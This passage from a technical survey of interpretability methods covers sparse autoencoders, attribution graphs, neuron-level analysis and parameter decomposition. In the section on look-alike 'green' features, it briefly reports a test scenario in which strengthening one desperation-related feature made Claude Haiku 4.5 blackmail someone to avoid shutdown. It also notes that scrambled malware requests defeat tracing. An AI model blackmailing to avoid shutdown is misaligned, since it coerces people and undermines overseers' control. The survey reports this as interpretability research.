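$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is an activation vector from the model, z lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so a good SAE for the two-neuron layer would have three columns, one per concept. There are usually many times more features than dimensions in x. Training minimises

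$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + S(z)$$

where S penalises having many active features. In a TopK SAE, the function σ keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any value below a learned threshold and does use a penalty. Either way, training rewards a small error and a short list of active features. It does not reward features that people can understand or that the model uses.

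An SAE reconstructs its input activation, so it describes what the activation contains. A *transcoder* has the same structure but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third type, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a model builds up the same signal over ten layers, one cross-layer feature can represent all ten steps.

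Features often make better circuits than neurons do. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues used the same method to search for feature circuits and neuron circuits in an image classifier. The feature circuits had an average faithfulness of 94.1% across different circuit sizes, compared with 61.4% for the neuron circuits. Sixteen people from outside the field also found the features easier to interpret. Some researchers now think that neurons in language models are more readable than comparisons like this suggest.

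### The dictionary's size sets the grain

The features in a dictionary change with its size. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Each candidate was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew, an effect called *feature splitting*. These narrower features may well be meaningful, for instance by representing different contexts for "during", but they are finer than the concept the researchers had in mind.

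A related problem is *feature absorption*, which Chanin and others named in 2024. A dictionary might have one feature for US cities and another for New York. Both should fire on New York, but if the New York feature's direction already includes what US cities have in common, that feature is enough on its own. Training rewards using fewer active features, so the general feature stops firing on New York. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The exceptions are hard to notice because the feature's strongest examples would still all be US cities, but anyone using it to detect US cities would miss two of the largest.

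A smaller SAE has more general features but captures less of what the model computes. Bussmann, Leask and others, cited by Engels and colleagues, found that larger SAEs learn finer versions of the smaller SAEs' features, and also features for things the smaller SAEs missed entirely. Leask and others concluded in 2025 that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units. Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, are designed to learn general and specific features together.

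The choice of training data affects the grain too. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation instead of on single tokens. In one example, an assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95 (it is 88). The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When a language model judged which set of features described a whole turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often include specific words. Both SAEs describe the same layer of the same model, and which one is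 better depends on whether we want to know what went wrong or exactly what the assistant wrote.

### Two features for green

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that these labels can be too coarse even when the features are fine-grained enough. When asked for the colour of grass, a Claude model activated two features that both looked like "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

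The two features differ in what they connect to. One feeds features for naming colours, and the other feeds those for hexadecimal colour codes, such as 00FF00 for green. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature did change the answer, to the code for blue.

The researchers then assembled ten groups of look-alike features in which only one affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions. Adding each feature's most important downstream connections improved the score to 0.355, which is still poor. The researchers also tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI system can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail when strengthened. The others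 had similar examples, but their connections suggested they were about discussing desperation rather than acting on it. An auditor who relied on the descriptions could easily have monitored the wrong feature.

### Features that tile a curve

Feature splitting has a simple cause if a model does not represent some concepts as single directions. The days of the week form a loop, and temperatures run along a continuous range. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents many such concepts along curves and curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. The curves affect the model's behaviour, since moving an activation smoothly from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones also changed the model's predictions smoothly.

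A circle in a plane shows what a dictionary can do with such a concept. If two features may be active at once, four features along the positive and negative axes reproduce every point exactly. If only one may be active, the SAE has to cover the circle with features pointing in different directions and use the nearest. For a circle of radius 1 and evenly spaced features:

| Features | Longest error | Average squared error |
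|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.013 |

Each doubling of the number of features cuts the squared error to roughly a quarter, so splitting the circle further always reduces the error. No number of features is the right one, and rotating the whole set gives an equally good dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may explain why two training runs on the same model often produce different features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies how structures like this circle affect the benefit of adding features.

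Real SAEs fall between the two extremes. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer of the Llama model and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For a typical manifold, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, and individual features covered overlapping stretches of it. On the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs had some features that respond to the last digit, and so fire every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a feature labelled as cold weather at one end of the curve and another labelled as extreme heat at the other.

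Each of these labels is accurate, but reading them one by one would not reveal that the model has a temperature scale. Turning up a single feature also tends to push the activation off the curve instead of along it, which may be why steering with single features is often unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues partly recovered the curves by grouping features that tend to fire together or to exclude each other. They found temperature, colour and a scale of uncertainty about scientific measurements that nobody had been looking for. They regard the method as a workaround because many features respond to several things, which blurs the groups.

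### Is the error worse than noise?

However fine the features are, they never add up to the whole activation. The remainder, x − x̂, is the *reconstruction error*. It would matter little if it were noise that the model ignores. To test this, Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. He compared this with replacing each activation by a random point at the same distance from it. Over two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. (The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

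Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for why SAE reconstructions do more damage on average than random points. The reconstructions tend to be slightly too short, but shortening the original activations by the same amount had almost no effect. The gap also remained when he replaced the activation for only one token, so it didn't come from errors building up over a text. Many reconstructions did about as little damage as random points, while others did far more.

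Random points may be too easy a comparison. A random error in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction that later layers read from, so an error of length 1 typically changes a reading by only about 0.036, compared with 1 for an error along that direction. One commenter on Gurnee's post argued that a good SAE should therefore do worse than noise, because its mistakes lie along real features. According to Engels and colleagues, two later studies found that the gap disappeared when SAE errors were compared with equally large steps in the direction from one real activation to another.

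SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful compared with other errors that involve directions the model uses. This is only partly reassuring, because it also means that the part of an activation the SAE misses contains things the model uses.

### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues tested how well SAE errors can be predicted linearly from the original activations. They took about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted a matrix to predict the error from the activation. If a dictionary has no feature for some direction, the error will contain the activation's component along that direction, which a matrix can compute. For example, if a dictionary covers only the first two of three coordinates, the activation (3, 1, 2) leaves the error (0, 0, 2), which is the activation with its first two coordinates set to zero.

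The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error from the activation, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70–95% of its variance explained. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, so researchers can guess which tokens a larger SAE will reconstruct poorly before they train it.

Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts. The *nonlinear error* is the part the matrix cannot predict. As dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active features fixed, the nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed about the same size, while the predictable error shrank. They attribute the portion that disappears with scale to *absent features*, which a larger dictionary would learn. When they extrapolated the trend to ever larger dictionaries, some predictable error remained, which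 they call the *linear error*. The boundary between these last two parts depends on the extrapolation, so it is less certain than the boundary with the nonlinear error.

The nonlinear error does seem to differ in kind from the predictable error. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each component separately, the one for the nonlinear component left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable one, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. A better method for choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The nonlinear error still affects the model's performance, since each component raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

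Tiled curves could be one source of the nonlinear error. With eight features around the circle, the error depends on how far a point lies from the nearest feature, and the best matrix predicts only about 5% of the error's variance. But adding features would shrink this error for any single circle, so tiling alone would not explain why the nonlinear part stays constant. Whatever the cause, Engels and colleagues' results suggest that training bigger dictionaries will not remove all of the error.

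### A small rise in loss can be a large loss of ability

SAE studies often report *loss recovered*, which compares the damage from inserting the SAE with the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

L is the model's average loss when predicting the next token. Deleting a whole layer's residual stream leaves the model close to guessing, so the denominator is large. If the loss is 2 normally, 3 with the SAE and 13 after the deletion, the SAE recovers 91%, even though a rise from 2 to 3 makes a language model much worse.

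Lucius Bushnaq, first author of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argues that we should instead ask how much training compute would produce a model as bad as the one with the SAE inserted. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and every tenfold increase in compute cuts the remainder by 30%. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of about 2.13. An SAE that raised the loss by the same 0.13 would score almost 99% on loss recovered but would cancel the benefit of nine-tenths of the training compute.

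The figures for real models are similar. When OpenAI researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs do worse. These losses are for a single SAE at one layer, but a circuit made of features needs SAEs at many layers, and their errors may add up.

Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, agreed that compute is a better scale and called the usual baseline misleading. But he proposed judging SAEs on how well people can explain when each feature activates, as well as on reconstruction. The second criterion is essential because the neurons themselves would give a perfect reconstruction. Neel Nanda also agreed with the argument, but pointed out that the right curve for converting loss into compute is usually hard to find. He guessed that SAEs can be useful despite the damage, and that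 researchers should judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

The compute figure does not show which abilities the dictionary misses. Most tokens are easy to predict, and a fraction of a large model's mechanisms may be enough to predict them. A model with an SAE inserted could therefore sound fluent while lacking the mechanism behind some rare behaviour that a safety researcher wants to find. An easy check is to talk to the degraded model and see what it does worse.

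### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *attribution graphs* are the most developed attempt to build circuits out of learned features. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then built a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers but uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP.

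The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded easy cases. This agreement is impressive for a model with all its MLPs replaced, but it is too low for the replacement to serve as an account of the original.

The researchers therefore make a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and add these errors back as fixed numbers. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position attends to every other) and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream. The local replacement then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

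Fixing all this makes the interactions between features linear. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up the connections between them along every direct route. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming influences. An attribution graph draws these influences as arrows between the active features, the prompt's tokens and the possible outputs. It can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes at the cost of about 20% of the explained behaviour.

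When Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, the graph shows one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that computes its last digit. The researchers tested this by reversing the features for the 6 in 36. Haiku answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 in 59 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change in both tests, but not the exact digit in the second.

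The local replacement's outputs match the original's exactly because the added errors guarantee it, so the match isn't evidence that the two work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement to a straight line that touches a curve at one point. When they made the same changes to both models, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the gap grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries were worse at matching the size of the effects. The graph was still a useful guide to which features matter to each other, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between its predicted influences and the measured effects of removing features.

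The cross-layer design also adds a distortion. On a prompt about capital cities, a graph built from single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model builds up the signal step by step.

### Nodes that come from nowhere

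The errors that the researchers add back appear in the graph as *error nodes*. These influence other nodes but have no inputs, so an explanation can't be traced back past them. When the model refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Such text is rare in training data, so the dictionary handles it badly. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who attack a model often use unusual text on purpose.

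The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To find out why the model invented a fact, a researcher would need to know what had suppressed those features, and would have to guess which of the millions of inactive features to examine. Comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person helped in this case.

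Zhuo and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by using more features in the layers that most need them. Earlier TopK designs activate the same number of features at every layer. On the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, ten features per layer left less than 4% of the variance unexplained in the last layer but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Zhuo and colleagues fixed only the total, at 360 features per token, and let training distribute them across layers. Layer 16 ended up with about 14 features and the last layer with about one.

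The average unexplained variance fell from 27.6% to 27.1%, which made the attribution graphs slightly more complete. The *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output that the graph traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens, rose by 0.04. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partial explanations, rose by 0.008. These gains are small for a method published in November 2026, and more than a quarter of the variance remains unexplained. The researchers also excluded tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of them the first token of a text, from both training and testing, so the dictionary's errors on those tokens could be much larger.

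### Why the model looked there

Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph records what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that a feature for "Sally" led to the output, and leaves out the more interesting question of why the model attended to that earlier word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise showed that Haiku answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues called the graphs essentially useless for many prompts of this kind.

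Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the residual stream at two positions, the one that looks (q) and the one it looks at (k). If each is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

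Here $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the directions of features active at the two positions, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their strengths, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, but a few often dominate.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features at option B, more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. In the other example, the heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested typical names for aunts. They had to do this in 3–10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they kept the remaining heads' attention patterns fixed. Other heads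 had therefore probably been compensating, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

The method explains an attention score, but the attention a position receives also depends on the scores of all other positions. Researchers still have to search by hand for whatever lowered those other scores. Kamath and colleagues also had to switch from transcoders to SAEs at every layer, because the number of routes through successive attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features. Because of this switch, the steps through MLPs are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt at hand.

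Others have tried to reduce the number of pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few readable parts, and a query and a key score highly when they line up within one of them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that each head attends to fewer positions. In ten attribution graphs for GPT-2, covering IOI, greater-than and two other tasks, the retrained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the influence. Those graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original's attention may work differently.

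## Individual neurons and pieces of the weights as units

A dictionary's features belong to a second network, and they never add up to the whole activation. Neurons avoid both problems, because the model itself computes with them and their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output. Researchers turned away from neurons because they seemed uninterpretable. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and the best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found clear cases of superposition but also neurons that seemed dedicated to one concept. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

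### Which numbers count as neurons?

Neurons got a poor reputation in circuit research partly because earlier studies that compared them with SAE features used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the MLP's hidden values instead. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden value separately, which favors a distinct role for each one, but nothing comparable singles out the output coordinates.

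They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". They ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones as a circuit, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, as in the IOI tests, but here they first subtract from both the logit difference that remains when every unit is ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1, and the score should be 0 when they ablate only the circuit.

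With integrated gradients, a standard method for ranking units, circuits of hidden values were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. A better ranking method, RelP, closed the gap with SAE features. Integrated gradients changes a unit's value in small steps and averages the gradient over them, which took ten backward passes here. RelP needs only one because it treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. For example, the function x·σ(x) becomes multiplication by 0.88 when x is 2. RelP uses this simplified model only to rank the units, and the final tests ran on the original model. With RelP's ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The model has 458,752 neurons at every token.

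The connections between the neurons were far less compact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic's researchers had found similar groups in a different model using a cross-layer transcoder. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". Intervening on a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. These neurons do much of what their descriptions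 suggest, but the six groups include fewer than a tenth of the selected neurons.

### From what activates a neuron to what it writes

Researchers have usually described a neuron by the texts that activate it. This leaves out what it contributes to the rest of the model. In the gated MLPs of most current language models, a neuron's activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(s) = s\,\sigma(s)$$

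where x is the residual stream vector and g and u are two directions that the neuron reads. The neuron then adds a·w to the stream, where w is a fixed vector. If g·x is 4 and u·x is −2, the activation is about −7.9, so the neuron pushes the stream strongly along −w. If g·x is −4 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only 0.14. Because a neuron can push in either direction, researchers often treat its positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a neuron is accordingly a steering vector that the context switches on.

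*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that is active both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes unrelated topics when judged by its inputs, but its output has the single function of adding "John". An automated description based on the activating texts did not mention "John".

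Since w never changes, a neuron whose vector combined "John" with an unrelated concept, such as "tax", would write both whenever it fired in that direction. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers, so researchers may not need a new vocabulary for each layer.

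These readings rely on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a vector inside the model into words. It uses one linear map per layer, computed by averaging gradients over many token positions. Anthropic reports that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, and that a newer version which mostly discards them is more reliable. The 1% figure could therefore leave out a second concept that the lens fails to translate.

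Describing a neuron's output as "adds John" explains what the neuron does to an answer, but predicting when it will fire still requires the list of contexts. A neuron with a readable output also doesn't necessarily hold a whole fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

### Were the famous examples misread?

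Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. The superposition explanation was that the network had run out of neurons and begun to pack unrelated things into the same ones.

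Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Since the change added no room, this is evidence against lack of room as the reason neurons are hard to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds, so a shortage of neurons made the concepts coarser but not arbitrary.

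Cammarata also revisited the circuit that had introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. The usual interpretation was that later neurons would recover the car from this combination. Cammarata found that no later neuron does this, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The experiment with the improved architecture is good evidence that a network can work without tangled neurons, but weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, which is a different network. Cammarata therefore retrained the original design and followed its least readable neurons as they developed. They had expanded into neighbouring concepts, a pattern Cammarata calls *recursive generalisation*. A neuron in a language model developed the same way. It first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which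 does not contain "iy". This history explains why the contexts share a neuron, but predicting when the neuron fires still requires knowing all of them.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had classed only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, but it used weaker tools and an older model. The new estimate also counts each pole separately, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two clean poles. Neurons also tend to respond weakly to related material. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds a little to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide and the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

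### What the weak activations may contain

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues measured Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more systematically. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. These strong activations were also the easiest to describe.

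The rise in loss is small for such a drastic cut, but not negligible. On the illustrative curve used earlier to convert loss into training compute, a rise from 2.0 to 2.058 would be equivalent to training with only about a third of the compute.

An average also doesn't show the combined effect of the weak activations. In each layer, the researchers kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and removed 3,776. Suppose each weak activation is 2% as strong as a typical strong one. If the weak ones point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 0.02 × √3,776, or 1.2, compared with √320, or 18, for the strong ones. If the weak ones all point in the same direction, their sum has a length of about 0.02 × 3,776, or 76. The small rise in loss suggests that such alignment rarely matters on ordinary text, but it could still matter on a few unusual inputs. Anyone who examined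 only the strongest neurons would miss a mechanism that spread its effect thinly over thousands of them.

The result may also be partly specific to this model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous research group inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep. In every family of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

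| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Part of the increase in the number of neurons may come from the test, because the limit is 2.9% of the model's loss, and a larger model starts with a lower loss and so faces a stricter limit. But an explanation that names 286,000 neurons for one token is too long to read, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

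inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. With its neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. The router may do some of the sorting as well. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons responded to a narrow range of tokens, but they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead of the router. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

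### How hard were the tests?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. In one of three tests of these descriptions, a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is lenient because a description such as "Colorado" easily separates a passage about Denver from a random one, but might not separate it from a passage about Utah.

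In a second, harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and then substituted activations that a model had simulated from the description alone. In the range where neurons fire strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The remaining 27% might come from imprecision about how strongly a neuron fires, or from a context that the description omits. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second role involving tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would do well on most passages and fail on the rare ones, like the explanation that missed the two-neuron network's exception.

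In the third test, the judge model used the descriptions to write new text, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, because the test goes beyond the examples the descriptions were based on.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why such checks matter. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the people's emotions. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper notes that SAEs, probes and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. Tigges and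 colleagues did compare neurons with random directions. With hundreds of thousands of neurons to describe, some descriptions will also fit by chance, so tests on fresh text are essential.

The result could depend on the choice of that text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters argues that safety researchers mostly want to understand novel situations. The writer suggests repeating the tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. Feature dictionaries have already failed on one such input, the malware request in scrambled letters. Using neurons as units leaves no reconstruction error there, but the neurons might still fire in combinations that their descriptions don't predict.

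### Superposition refuted or redefined?

Even if nearly every neuron has one function, the residual stream can be in superposition. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons write to a stream with 768 dimensions, where at most 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular. Unless most neurons write the same few things, their output vectors must overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model without spare capacity to use compression in the stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where interference would add too much noise.

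Linsefors, who contributed to the work on parameter decomposition, also cites a count from it. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the MLPs contain 12,288 neurons. The method used 9,972 pieces of weight for the whole model, including attention, so it did not need more mechanisms than neurons. This evidence is only as strong as the case that those pieces are the model's real mechanisms.

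A network can also store more facts than it has neurons without giving any neuron an arbitrary role. Twenty neurons taken three at a time give 1,140 combinations, each of which could represent a different fact. This could also be called superposition, but it leads to a different prediction. The neurons behind a fact should look related to it if the fact combines meaningful parts, and irrelevant if unrelated facts share neurons arbitrarily. Shone and Dunlap mostly found related neurons.

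The 2026 studies are therefore evidence against arbitrary packing in MLP neurons, at least for strong activations on ordinary text, but not against overlapping directions in the residual stream. They also change what counts as one concept, so that a neuron that adds "John" in unrelated contexts now qualifies when it previously would not have. Independent labelling would help show how much of the improvement comes from this change, and inneratom-ai has promised to test the 90% estimate this way.

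### Splitting the weights

A neuron is part of an MLP, so a return to neurons leaves attention without a comparable unit. Parameter decomposition can split any weight matrix, including those in attention layers. The difficulty is that a matrix has infinitely many splits. The matrix that copies a two-number input unchanged is, for example, both

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

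Suppose every input to the network is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). The network then needs both pieces of the split on the left for each input, but only one piece of the split on the right. Parameter decomposition looks for splits like the one on the right, so the split it finds depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made every component as large as the whole network and used gradients to estimate which components mattered on an input. A hundred components therefore took a hundred times the model's memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition replaced them with simple pieces of individual matrices, and tested which pieces mattered by ablating them at random. The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. It works as follows:

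1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces plus a remainder, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$, and keep the remainder small.
2. Train a second network to give every piece a *causal importance*, $g_c$, between 0 and 1 at each token.
3. Multiply each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, and a piece with importance 0 may be weakened by any amount or removed.
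4. Run the model with the altered weights and compare its predictions with the original's. Choose some of the multipliers at random and others by gradient ascent, to make the predictions differ as much as possible.
5. Adjust the pieces and their importances so that the predictions stay close, few pieces matter at each token, and each piece matters on few tokens.

The model's output should stay the same under every allowed combination of ablations, which is a stricter requirement than staying the same when all the unimportant pieces are removed at once. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output of 5 and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output at 5, but removing only the first gives 2 and removing only the second gives 8, so both count as important. This requirement is close to conditional irrelevance applied to the weights, where no change to the other pieces should affect the output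 as long as the important ones are fixed.

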